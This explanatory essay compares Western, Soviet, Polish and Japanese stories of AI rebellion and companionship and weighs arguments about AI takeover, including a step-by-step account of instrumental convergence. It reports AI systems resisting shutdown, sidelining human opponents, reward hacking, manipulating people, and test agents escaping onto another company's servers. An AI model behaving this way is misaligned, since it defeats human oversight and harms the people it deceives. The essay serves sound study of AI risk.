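# How different cultures imagine the future of AI, and whether fear of an AI takeover is a Western idea

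## The claim that the West fears AI and the East welcomes it

An AI takeover is a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, rather than people, hold decisive power over what happens in the world. European and American writers have imagined versions of it for more than a century, usually as a revolt of robots against their makers. Since the 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have also argued that a takeover could really happen, for reasons that have little to do with revolt. Others answer that the worry is Western. They trace it to the religion, history and cinema of Europe and North America, and say that people in East Asia, who grew up with other stories, expect to get on well with intelligent machines.

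That answer rests on the common claim that Western cultures fear intelligent machines and East Asian cultures welcome them. The claim matters because regulators have begun to address the loss of human control over AI in their rules, and they may be preparing for the wrong thing if that danger exists only in one culture's stories.

### The contrast at its strongest

In this contrast, the Terminator represents the West and Astro Boy the East. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network that has tried to exterminate humanity sends a humanlike killing machine back in time to murder the mother of the future leader of the resistance. Astro Boy, the hero of a Japanese comic that Osamu Tezuka began in 1952, is a robot child who protects people. The city of Niiza, north of Tokyo, has registered him as a resident. The film is a rebellion story, in which artificial beings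 turn against the people who made or own them. Astro Boy usually stands for the companion story, in which an artificial being lives with people as a friend, helper or family member.

In December 2005, *The Economist* wrote that robots are often a threat in Western popular culture, whereas "most Japanese view robots as friendly and benign" (quoted in the 2006 blog post *Robots and Japan*). Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, a technology research centre in Massachusetts, made the claim much more fully in 2018 in *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*. He recalled a meeting in the late 1980s where a Japanese professor showed a picture of a factory robot. It wore a cap and had a name, and the workers treated it as a colleague.

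The usual explanation for Western fear of AI begins with the Christian belief that God makes living things and sets human beings above the rest. A person who builds an artificial human therefore trespasses on God's work, and in the stories that person tends to be punished. Ito emphasizes the special rank of human beings, and also wonders whether the fear of robots draws on slave-owning societies' fear that the oppressed would rise up and change places with their owners. Japan, on this account, never had slavery on an industrial scale.

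For Japan, writers point to Shinto, the country's indigenous religion, in which spirits inhabit rocks, tools and houses as well as living things. The idea that made objects, including robots, can have a spirit is called techno-animism. On this account, people who already believe a tool can have a spirit have no need to defend a line between people and things when a machine begins to talk. The cartoonist Tezuka credited Buddhism instead. In a remark quoted in the MIT Media Lab essay, he said that Japanese people do not set humans apart from the world around them, and so accept robots along with insects and rocks. For China, the usual explanation is harmony. Confucian and Daoist thinkers placed humans within an order that includes heaven and earth, and on this reading a new kind of intelligent being should be given a place in that order, whereas a Christian might see it as a rival.

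These explanations are a little too simple. Shinto can explain Japan at most, and China, Korea and Vietnam would each need a different explanation. Ito admits that the West also has friendly robots, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars*. In the Goethe-Institut's *Why are humans scared of robots?*, a clinical psychologist praises the earlier researcher Frédéric Kaplan for comparing the West with Japan alone, because attitudes across Asia vary too much for a single comparison. Kanta Dihal, a science communication specialist who has studied AI stories around the world, agrees that Japanese depictions of AI have been mostly positive since the twentieth century. But in an interview, Digital Earth's *Break the Digital Monoculture*, Dihal called the appeal to spirits a "shortcut explanation" for something much more complex.

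### Stories, attitudes and forecasts

The contrast also mixes up a culture's stories, its people's attitudes and its experts' forecasts, which call for different kinds of evidence. Researchers study stories by reading and watching them, and attitudes by asking people or testing how they react. They judge forecasts by their premises.

Japanese attitudes toward robots can't be inferred from Japanese comics. Hagerty and Rubinov's *Global AI Ethics* (2019), a review of more than 800 articles and books on the social effects of AI and related technologies, repeats the familiar contrast between the Terminator and Astro Boy and suggests that the comic may have made Japanese people less hesitant about living with robots. But it also reports that when companies and planners tried to bring robots into elder care in Japan, most families were rather unwilling to use them and preferred the human touch,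 though this preference doesn't imply fear of a takeover. Surveys comparing Japan with Western countries have had mixed results. Bartneck's *Who like androids more* (2008) found that Americans liked robots more on average than Japanese participants did, while *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, by Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, found British people more negative than Japanese people.

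Stories about AI also differ from forecasts. In The Good Robot's podcast interview *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, the philosopher describes stories about AI as a mythology, made up of imaginative stories that explain the world and carry values but do not straightforwardly try to predict the future. The best-known forecast of trouble from AI, Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), opens by warning against attributing human passions to machines. It borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points to old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, as though an alien would find the same things attractive as the artist. Imagining a machine that hates its makers is the same mistake. Stories and the people who work on AI are still connected, as Cave also points out that many leading figures in the field say science fiction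 shaped them as children.

### What experts mean by losing control

Official documents seldom mention takeover. They usually refer to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) quotes, describes people losing the ability to direct a model reliably, modify it or shut it down.

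Loss of control and takeover overlap but are not the same. A program that copied itself onto servers nobody could find would be out of control but have almost no power. A takeover can also happen without a struggle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts as loss of control both cases in which AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to contain them and cases in which people passively cede control. Only the active kind resembles a rebellion story. The *Safety Report* covers the active kind in its chapter on loss of control and most of the passive kind in a chapter on human autonomy.

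The active kind usually involves misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Misalignment can be mundane. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Its designers rewarded the wrong thing, but a system can also learn the wrong lesson from the right reward. The *Safety Report* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

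Experts differ enormously on how likely such faults are to grow into loss of control. Some find it implausible, while others take the possibility of human extinction seriously. In February 2026 the *Safety Report* said that current systems were well short of the necessary abilities, several of which researchers had seen only in laboratories. That summer, during a test at OpenAI, AI agents got onto the internet and spent days inside another company's servers.

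### Instrumental convergence, step by step

The standard argument that a machine could resist the people in charge of it, even without ambition, hatred or fear of death, is called instrumental convergence. It holds that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to protect itself and gain resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version in 2008, and Bostrom named it.

1. Suppose an AI system acts so as to bring about some goal and is good at finding means to it. The goal can be anything: winning at chess, curing a disease, making paperclips.
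2. For nearly every such goal, the system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more resources to work with.
3. So the system has a reason to secure these things, even if it places no value on them for their own sake.
4. People can switch the system off or rewrite its goal, and they hold resources that it could use. It therefore has some reason to stop them from interfering.
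5. If the system is capable enough to succeed, and nothing in its goals weighs heavily enough against doing so, people lose control.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives the example of a chess computer that only aims to win but still has reason not to want anyone to turn it off mid-game. The argument doesn't rely on resentment, but it assumes that the system behaves like an agent with a goal, which not every AI system does.

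Step 5 also needs three assumptions from outside the argument, which Tarsney (2025) sets out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The first is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a more intelligent machine isn't automatically a kinder one. The second is that developers find it hard to be sure, before they release a system, that they have trained the unwanted tendency out of it. The third is that the system is powerful enough for its pursuit of power to be catastrophic.

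Tarsney also defines "almost any goal" precisely. A utility function represents what an agent ultimately wants by assigning every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1. Tarsney draws this function at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other and rules out no region of possible functions. Roughly, a goal is convergent if an agent with such randomly drawn wants is more likely than not to pursue it. Power passes this test on several definitions, but often no definition that passes can rank an agent's options, and then the theory predicts nothing about the agent's choice. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which are unfortunately the ones people worry about.

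Thorstad argues that AI systems would not necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to them. Money would help with most of a person's aims, yet few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. A takeover argument must show that AI systems will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the leading formal theorem shows this. As evidence that modern systems are not so single-minded, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The orthogonality thesis suggests a reply, that a system may know what people value without acting on it. A refusal in conversation is better evidence that a system has this knowledge than that it would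 act on it. So the dispute comes down to how badly misaligned capable systems are likely to be, and fictional characters such as the Terminator and Astro Boy are not evidence about that.

### A map of the stories

The Global AI Narratives project, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge ran from 2018 to 2022, is the main scholarly attempt to survey stories about AI around the world. It extended an earlier study with the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, that covered only the English-speaking West. Dihal, who led the global project, recalled that the English-language material was narrow: "it's always the Terminator or Asimov's laws", the rules of conduct that the novelist Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots. The grant record, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global AI Narratives*, lists the faults in English-language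 stories that the team wanted to correct. The stories dwelt on human-shaped robots and ignored the real technology, represented few kinds of people, and swung between extremes in a way that distorted policy debate.

According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the project's money came from the Templeton foundation, which awarded $229,960, the Leverhulme Trust, and DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit of the AI developer that is now Google DeepMind. The team planned ten workshops of a day or two, each in a different region outside Britain and North America, where science fiction scholars, artists, AI researchers, philosophers and anthropologists would compare what they knew. It scheduled Japan and Singapore first.

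The result was *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of 25 chapters edited by Cave and Dihal. After an introduction and a comparison of what AI means in different cultures, the book has six chapters on Europe, six on the Americas and the Pacific, four on Africa, the Middle East and South Asia together, and seven on East Asia. One chapter is about Hollywood. The contributors write about ancient philosophy, comics, visual art and government policy as well as novels. In their review from Hanoi, *Toward a pluralism of perspectives on AI*, Ho and Hoang (2024) valued the book as a defence against a future in which one or two perspectives dominate everyone's picture of AI.

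A book of this design can show that a story exists and explain what it meant to the people who told it. It can't show how common the story is, since each contributor chose the works, let alone whether readers believed it. In the same project, Dihal found that people almost everywhere know the Terminator, partly because colonial rule had suppressed local traditions and left a gap for imported ones. A fear of robots in India or Brazil may therefore have come from America, so finding it there would not show that people arrive at it independently.

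The first question is whether takeover scenarios dominate discussion because of cultural contingency, meaning that they became widespread because of one culture's history and would not have done so elsewhere. A culturally contingent belief can still be true, and whether its origin should lower anyone's confidence in it is a separate question. The second question is which possible futures English-language writers and forecasters have overlooked, and which ones people who started from other traditions would add. This question would remain even if the takeover argument were sound.

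## Rebellion stories in Europe, the Soviet Union and Hollywood

In one of the earliest stories about machines displacing people, the machines do not rebel. In *Erewhon* (1872), a novel by the English writer Samuel Butler, a traveller reaches a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. A professor there had argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals. He said manufacturers were breeding them by copying the better designs and scrapping the rest, and people relied on machines too heavily to stop. He predicted that people would one day live under machines as horses and dogs live under people, and that the machines might well treat them kindly. His argument started a civil war. The side that believed him won and destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years.

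Butler was at least half joking, but the professor's future is close to what the Singapore Consensus now describes as people passively ceding control. Manufacturers compete, people come to need what they make, and power shifts to the machines. None of this requires a machine to hate anyone, or even to have a plan.

### A workers' revolt on Rossum's island

The revolt came from Prague. Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in 1920, and it gave the world the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Čapek's Robots are not metal. The factory mixes them from artificial flesh in vats, and they look like people. The English version of 1923 is a loose one, which the bibliographic site Author Wars calls "badly mangled", so its plot is a safer guide than its wording. It goes like this:

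1. A scientist named Rossum learns to make living matter and tries to build a man, to prove that God is unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, sees a product. He leaves out whatever doesn't help with work, such as happiness, because the best worker is the cheapest one.
2. The company sells Robots at $150 each. Their labour costs three-quarters of a cent an hour. Harry Domin, the general manager, admits that every worker in the world will lose their job, but promises that goods will then cost almost nothing and people will live only to perfect themselves.
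3. Helena Glory comes to the factory island on behalf of a Humanity League that wants to free the Robots. She ends up marrying Domin. Now and then a Robot throws down its tools and gnashes its teeth, and the managers, who think this is a mechanical fault, have it ground up in a stamping mill. Helena thinks it is a soul.
4. Over the next ten years, workers in America smash Robots, and people arm the Robots against them. Governments then use Robots as soldiers. People stop having children.
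5. At Helena's request the company's physiologist, Dr Gall, secretly makes a few hundred Robots more like people. One of them, Radius, refuses to work. He doesn't want a master, he tells Helena, and he wants to be master over people.
6. Robot workmen, sailors and soldiers at Le Havre found an organisation. It orders Robots everywhere to kill all mankind, spare the factories and railways, and go back to work. Robots besiege the managers and kill everyone except Alquist, the builder.
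7. A year later the Robots are dying out. They can't reproduce, and Helena has burned the formula for making them. The play ends with two Robots who have fallen in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

Čapek wrote the play three years after the Russian Revolution, and the revolt closely follows the pattern of a workers' uprising. The Robots' appeal echoes the call at the end of the *Communist Manifesto* for workers of all countries to unite. They call man a parasite, and they spare Alquist because "he works with his hands like the Robots". Like employers who fear their workers, the managers plan to protect themselves by building "National Robots" with different colours and languages who will hate one another.

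The play also presents the Robots as slaves. When Helena says her town council "engaged" Robots as street sweepers, Domin corrects her and says the council bought them. He dreams of humanity as an aristocracy living off "millions of mechanical slaves". Radius later justifies the killing by pointing to the example people set: "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings." Čapek complained that critics paid too much attention to the machines. In a reply quoted on Seton Hill University's page on the play, he wrote that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

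While they wait to die, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Gall blames himself for making the Robots more human. Busman, who keeps the accounts, replies that Gall altered only about one Robot in a million. He blames the number of Robots, and says that demand, not the management, controlled the output. Gall has already explained that universities petitioned for limits on production, but the shareholders refused, governments wanted larger armies, and manufacturers kept ordering. The historian Jill Lepore, in Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, is interested in how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them, which stories of robot apocalypse tend to skip. Čapek's explanation, which would fit easily into a policy paper today, is that competing buyers each had a reason to order more.

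### Asimov's reply

By the late 1930s American magazines had printed so many stories about robots turning on their makers that the young Isaac Asimov was tired of them. He thought engineers would build safeguards into robots, as they do into other dangerous products. His Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942), forbid a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. A robot must also obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

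Asimov's laws of robotics prevent rebellion, but his stories show them going wrong in other ways. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually tell a robot to fetch some selenium. The robot is expensive, so its makers have strengthened its instinct for self-protection. It meets a danger near the selenium and ends up running in circles at the distance where the order and its self-protection balance, while the men run out of time.

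In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that manage the world economy conclude that they must protect humanity as a whole. Since humanity would suffer without them, they must first protect themselves, so they quietly push their human opponents out of positions of influence. These machines take over while obeying their safety rules and wishing people well. The story also contains a central step of the instrumental convergence argument, that a machine will protect itself as a means to some other goal, nearly sixty years before Omohundro's paper.

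### Hollywood's machines and their reasons

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and reports a fault that doesn't exist. Two astronauts agree to disconnect it. HAL finds out, kills one of them along with three crew members in hibernation, and tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardize. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year, HAL also acts because its orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew conflict with its design for accurate reporting.

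In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), from a novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, the machine's motive is even plainer. The United States puts a computer, Colossus, in sole charge of its nuclear weapons to prevent war. Colossus joins up with its Soviet counterpart, fires missiles when politicians cut the connection, and then takes control of the world for the same reason.

Even Skynet, the network behind the killing machine in *The Terminator*, is less spiteful than its reputation suggests. In the 1984 film, it decides that all people are a threat to it. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet's operators had panicked and tried to switch it off. Hewitt (2026) recalls in *A Cyberpunk Blueprint for Hollywood's AI Dreams* that by then Skynet was the only artificial intelligence anyone wanted to talk about.

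The machines in other stories are more resentful. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a war computer keeps the last five people alive so that it can torture them. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines farm people for energy and keep their minds in a simulated world, and one of the programs that police this world explains at length how much people disgust it. *The Animatrix* (2003), a set of short companion films, gives a history much like Čapek's. A servant robot kills its owner to avoid being scrapped, people massacre robots in response, and the surviving robots set up their own state, which human governments attack.

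### Obedient robots in the East, indifferent ones in Poland

The label "Anglo-American" fits this history badly. Hollywood adopted the plot of a Czech play staged in New York in 1922. The Soviet writer Aleksei Tolstoy adapted the same play in 1924 as *The Revolt of the Machines*.

But Soviet authors soon changed the plot. Anton Pervushin's chapter in Cave and Dihal's collection *Imagining AI* is about two figures, the evil robot and the funny robot. An earlier title, listed by the bookseller Abbey's, called them the main AI concepts in Soviet science fiction. The film *Loss of Sensation* (1935) shows the evil kind. Its robots have the letters R.U.R. on their chests, but they have no will of their own, and the rebels are human workers. An engineer in a capitalist country builds the robots in the hope that cheap goods will bring capitalism down. The owners send them against strikers instead,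 and the engineer is killed by his own machines. The workers then seize the controls and turn the robots against the owners.

In 1950 *Time* magazine put an early American computer on its cover and asked whether man could build a superman. Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, replied with a scornful article, recounted in Strategic Study India (2015). He wrote that the capitalist's "sweet dream" was to replace class-conscious workers, and soldiers who might refuse to fight, with obedient robots. Agapov's fear of robots that do exactly what their owners want is in some ways better grounded than the fear of revolt, since it needs no assumptions about what a machine might come to want.

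Funny robots are more common in Soviet children's stories and space adventures. Yevgeny Veltistov's books and a popular 1979 television film feature Electronic, a robot boy like Astro Boy, who escapes from his inventor's suitcase, changes places with a schoolboy and wants to be human. In *Planet of the Storms* (1962), a clumsy robot called John accompanies an expedition to Venus and comically defends capitalism.

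Other Eastern Bloc writers worried about machines that could pass for human. The Bulgarian novelist Lyuben Dilov added a fourth law to Asimov's three, requiring a robot to always identify itself as a robot (reproduced in Doug Belshaw's *What can dreams of a communist robot utopia teach us*). Dilov was responding to designers who kept making robots look and act more human.

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem moved furthest from the rebellion story. In *The Invincible* (1964), a crew lands on a planet where abandoned machines have evolved into swarms of tiny metal insects. The swarms wipe the memories of anyone who threatens them, but they have no intelligence or feelings, and Rohan, the ship's second-in-command, realizes there is nobody to fight. In *Golem XIV* (1981), the American army builds a computer to plan wars. It becomes far more intelligent than its makers, loses interest in military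 matters, lectures scientists on humanity's limitations, and finally stops talking to them. Lem's essay *Summa Technologiae* (1964) describes a quieter danger he called "electrocracy", in which people let a machine regulate society and lose the ability to understand what it does.

Lem's machines fit a broader pattern in Soviet and Polish science fiction. Tereshchenko (2024), in *Tropes of Alterity in Soviet and Polish Science Fiction (1957-1992)*, reads the genre as political writing about power, in which the alien cannot be governed because nobody can understand it. That idea is arguably closer to present worries about AI than a robot army is. It also comes from countries left out of the usual contrast between a fearful West and a welcoming East.

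### Whose fears the films express

Hollywood decided what the rebels would look like, even if it did not invent the plot. Cave and Dihal, in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), point out that white actors play nearly all of them, including the androids of *Blade Runner* (1982), whose uprising clearly follows the model of a slave revolt. They also note that the same industry has often drawn its alien villains as East Asian, such as Ming the Merciless, the emperor in *Flash Gordon*. So the robots' whiteness can't be explained just by white film-makers treating white as the default.

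Cave and Dihal argue that people in white Western culture have long claimed intelligence, professional standing and power especially for white people. When they imagine beings that could outdo them, they picture better versions of themselves, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator. On this reading, the films express the fear of people who are used to being on top and can imagine losing their place only to someone like themselves. Cave and Dihal also worry that such images could steer public concern towards white professionals who may lose their jobs and away from the marginalised groups that AI is likely to hurt more.

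The chapter on American films in *Imagining AI*, "Fiery the Angels Fell", takes its title from a line spoken by the rebel android Roy Batty in *Blade Runner*. The line alters one from William Blake's poem about the American Revolution, in which the angels rise. The title fits because Americans inherited both a proud story of revolt against a master and a guilty one about being the masters. *Touching Menace* (2023), a University of Chicago dissertation, finds that popular and scientific fantasies of AI in American media are often stories of master and slave.

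Cave and Dihal call their method qualitative, and their interpretation is hard to test. They show who plays the robots, but not what audiences feel when they watch. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, asked for closer attention to gender and to the many ways in which films script whiteness. Cave and Dihal replied in *Race and AI* that this variety is part of their point, since white characters and white-looking machines get a wide range of roles while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones. The slave-revolt reading explains much of the machines' anger in these films, but less about HAL or Colossus, which did the jobs their makers gave them too well.

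### How much of the argument comes from the stories

Current arguments about AI takeover don't depend on the AI being angry. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that smarter-than-human AI would almost certainly kill everyone. In an older line quoted by the magazine Arc, Yudkowsky says the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Radius, by contrast, kills people in *R.U.R.* because of what they are and what they did to Robots.

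The endings differ as well, because a film needs survivors who fight back and machines they can beat. In 2002, Bostrom used the term "good-story bias" for people's tendency to find a future more plausible when it would make a good plot, which sudden extinction would not.

Still, the stories and the argument overlap. HAL resists being switched off because it has a mission to finish, and Colossus pursues the goal its designers gave it, with a result they never wanted. Some early versions of the argument drew directly on fiction. In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way that *Erewhon* describes. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, drew on tales about wishes. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he retold W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish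 for £200 on a magic charm and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. The charm does exactly what they asked, which makes the story a much better picture of misaligned AI than a robot uprising.

Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, concludes that the idea of AI as an existential risk originated in fiction, and that reading figurative stories literally causes real harm. This is a fair criticism of people who expect a machine to become conscious and resent its work. It is weaker against instrumental convergence, because that argument is about agents with almost any goal, while a story needs only one machine with one motive. No novel or film could establish the argument, and none of these was meant to. People have to assess it with decision theory and experiments on real systems. The stories gave early theorists examples and perhaps the confidence to take the question seriously,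 but most of the premises came from elsewhere.

Fiction probably does mislead people about what counts as a warning sign. In May 2025 a video spread widely because it seemed to show a Chinese humanoid robot, the Unitree H1, attacking its handlers. The robot had malfunctioned (Deseret News, 2026). Jokes about Skynet and HAL tend to follow when an AI model breaks out of its test environment, according to TechRadar's *If we don't like it, we'll kill it*. People who have learned about AI from these films will look for hostility, so they could miss the danger in a polite system with a badly chosen goal.

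## Japanese stories of robots as companions and as rebels

The rebellion story reached Japan almost as early as it reached Britain and America. A Japanese translation of Čapek's *R.U.R.* came out in 1923, and a Tokyo theatre staged the play the next year. One Japanese term for the play's Robots was *jinzō ningen*, "artificial human". Sun's *How the Image of “Robot” Changed in Japanese Modernism Period* describes how newspapers in Europe and America soon used the word "robot" for mechanical inventions, and how the Japanese picture of a robot changed too.

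A wave of Japanese robot fiction followed the translation of the play *R.U.R.* In Sanjūgo Naoki's "The Robot and the Weight of the Bed" (1931), a dying man plans to leave a robot behind to make sure his wife stays faithful. Nathan notes in *The translation of the play R.U.R. … led to a robot literature boom in Japan* that Japan was industrializing rapidly, and that these writers saw robots as possible threats to human life as well as tools. Unfamiliarity with the idea of dangerous robots therefore doesn't explain why later Japanese robots were friendly.

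### A robot that did no work

Makoto Nishimura, a biologist of about forty, saw the play in Tokyo. According to Schnapp's *Let Robots Be Robots*, it both moved and dismayed him. Nishimura thought Čapek was right about the ills of industrial society. But he also thought that if a robot is an image of a human being, picturing it as a slave without feelings degrades people too, so he set out to build a nobler one.

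In 1928 Nishimura, by then an editorial writer at the *Osaka Mainichi* newspaper, unveiled Gakutensoku at an exposition in Kyoto marking the coronation of Emperor Hirohito. Its name means "learning from the laws of nature". The giant, about three metres high, sat at a desk with a pen in its right hand and a lamp in its left. Nishimura gave it a crown of leaves, because leaves are the basis of all the world's food, and a face that combined features from peoples around the world, as a symbol of racial equality. At a prompt it closed its eyes as though to meditate. Then it opened them, the lamp came on, and it smiled and began to write.

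A turning cylinder, like the one in a music box, controlled the performance by pushing air through rubber tubes. Nishimura chose air over electric motors because he thought it made the movement more human. The machine couldn't learn, and Schnapp suspects it may have been partly a fake. It disappeared in the early 1930s, after tours abroad. The Osaka Science Museum displays a replica, and one of its curators, Yoshimi Hasegawa, told Satō in *Japan's First Robot* that Nishimura clearly did not design the machine for work. In the same years, the American company Westinghouse was publicising Herbert Televox, a mechanical servant that could answer the telephone in a limited way.

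Japan's first famous friendly robot was a reply to a Czech play, so it is hard to treat Japanese warmth toward robots as an old instinct untouched by the rebellion story. The message of equality also had limits, since Nishimura's robot toured Korea, then a Japanese colony.

### What Astro Boy wants and what people owe him

Osamu Tezuka read *R.U.R.* in 1938, when he was about ten, according to *The Robot as Subaltern* (2010), an essay on the blog New Savanna. In his own robot story, Dr Tenma, the head of Japan's Ministry of Science, loses his son in a traffic accident and builds a robot in the boy's image. He loves it at first, but becomes angry because it doesn't grow up, and sells it to a circus. His successor, Professor Ochanomizu, rescues the robot, builds it a family and sends it to primary school.

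In the Astro Boy stories, people usually cause the trouble. The robot Astro has 100,000 horsepower and a pair of machine guns in his backside, but he wants his family to be safe and his classmates to accept him. Instead they bully him, and he has to put up with it because robots must not harm people. In "Robot Land", the owner of a theme park keeps robot slaves underground to make weapons. In another story, a criminal working for an anti-robot candidate for mayor sends up exploding balloons that look like Astro.

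Tezuka never resolved what people owe robots in return for their service. New Savanna notes that Astro and his adult friends constantly say both that robots are the equals of humans and that robots exist to serve humans. Special laws are needed to make people treat robots decently, even though robots serve people by nature.

In a 1967 newspaper article, Tezuka wrote that *Astro Boy* was about the misunderstandings that might arise between people and robots, and that he had never meant to celebrate a glorious scientific civilisation. He had drawn on the humiliation of being beaten by American soldiers after the war because he couldn't make himself understood in English. New Savanna therefore interprets the robots as the Japanese under occupation and the humans as the occupiers. This fits the dates, since the occupation ended in April 1952, the month the series began, but it leaves out the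 people Japan itself had ruled until 1945. Either way, the comic is largely about discrimination, though it is usually used to represent harmony between people and machines.

*Doraemon*, which the cartoonist Fujiko F. Fujio began in 1969, fits the companion story much better. Doraemon is a robot cat from the twenty-second century. A descendant of Nobita, a lazy and unlucky schoolboy, sends the robot back in time because Nobita's failures will leave the family in debt. Doraemon lives and eats with Nobita's family and wants him to grow up able to manage his own life. He also carries a pocket full of marvellous gadgets, and Nobita begs for one, uses it to avoid homework or get back at a bully, and goes too far. The gadgets generally do what Nobita asks, so he has little reason to learn to solve his own problems. The danger, which is mild and played for laughs, is that Nobita will become dependent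 on Doraemon, not that Doraemon will rebel.

### Revolts in the same tradition

The plots of the Astro Boy stories don't support the common view, repeated in New Savanna's essay, that the stories have almost no hostile robots.

Tezuka drew a robot uprising in *Metropolis* (1949), before he created Astro. A crime boss orders an artificial child called Michi, whose maker hides it and raises it as his own. When Michi learns the truth, it turns on the crime boss, leads his slave robots against the city and declares war on the human race. Michi dies only because the radiation that powers its cells fades. Rintaro's 2001 film version changes much of the story. In it, a tycoon builds the robot girl Tima to rule humanity from a skyscraper. She connects herself to the tower, takes control of its weapons and, according to Ani-Gamers (2010), announces that this is a punishment for the way people have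 toyed with robots.

Astro himself joins a revolt in "The Blue Knight" (1965–66), which Astro Boy Online's *Volume 19* retells in detail:

1. A human nobleman marries a robot woman, beats her for objecting to his cruelty to his robot servants, and finally smashes her and her younger brother to pieces. Their elder brother becomes the Blue Knight, who attacks mines and scrapyards where robots suffer and doesn't mind if people die.
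2. The Blue Knight invites Astro to help build a robot nation. Astro refuses, because innocent people would be killed.
3. The police start testing every robot with a copy of the Blue Knight's sword. Any robot that can hold it without a shock must be of his kind and goes to the scrapyard. Astro's parents fail the test.
4. Astro rescues them and takes his family to join the rebels in the mountains, where the robots defeat a human army.
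5. The Blue Knight decides to execute his prisoners. Astro fights him over it, and is destroyed while saving the life of the Blue Knight's inventor.

In the sequel, Tenma rebuilds Astro to conquer the world, and Astro comes back cold and contemptuous of people. In "The Melanin Tribe" (1966), according to Astro Boy Online's *Astroboy Volume 20*, a robot prince plans to fire missiles full of disease germs around the world so that robots will rule. He is backed by robots from another planet who have already exterminated the humans there.

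The Slings and Arrows' *Astro Boy Volume 19* reports Tezuka's explanation that he came under pressure in 1965 to make Astro angrier, to match the mood of the times, and that he and his readers both disliked the change. The readers' reaction is a better argument for the East-West contrast than the comic's plots, because Tezuka could easily imagine a robot takeover, but his readers wanted the kind Astro back.

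Tezuka's work outside the series was bleaker. In the "Future" volume of *Phoenix*, which he began in 1967, people live in a few underground cities and let computers govern them. Two of the computers disagree about what to do with a fugitive, each insists it is right, and the war they start destroys every city. The computers do this without rebelling, because people had already given them the power to decide.

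Hostile machines are common in later Japanese animation and comics, and their motives vary more than the contrast would lead one to expect:

- In the television series *Casshan* (1973), a scientist builds a robot to clean up pollution. Lightning strikes it, and it decides that the cure for pollution is to get rid of people.
- In the film *Doraemon: Nobita and the Steel Troops* (1986), a robot army comes to Earth for slaves. The robots had abolished slavery among themselves and needed someone else to do the work. The heroes win by going back in time to have the robots' inventor remove a competitive streak from his first designs.
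- In Tsutomu Nihei's comic *Blame!* (1997–2003), automatic builders have been extending a city for thousands of years. People have lost the gene that let them give the machines orders, and the security system kills anyone without it.
- In Naoki Urasawa's *Pluto* (2003–09), a reworking of an Astro Boy story, the Blue Knight's counterpart has killed a human being. Astro Boy Wiki notes that examiners could find no flaw in it.

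*Blame!* is about as pure a loss-of-control story as any in English. In *Casshan*, as in the tomato-watering example but on a planetary scale, a machine achieves the goal it was given in a way no one intended.

### Machines that people are fond of

Satoshi Hase's novel *BEATLESS* (2012), about a contest over humanity's future, is harder to classify because the robot companion is also the danger. According to *Thoughts on Beatless by Satoshi Hase*, a Giant Bomb forum post, a magazine had commissioned designs for five pretty girls and hired Hase to write a story that would help sell them.

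Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless* is set about a century from now, when humanlike machines do most everyday work and a few dozen computers are far more intelligent than any person. Arato, a schoolboy, becomes the owner of a humanlike machine called Lacia. She tells him plainly that she has no soul, and he falls for her anyway. Hase calls her power over people the "analog hack". People can't help responding to a human shape as they would to a person, so a machine with the right face and manner can get around their judgement and steer them, even when they know what it is. The computer that designed Lacia is frustrated, and according to Manga Bookshelf, it engineered the events of the plot so that it could move forward.

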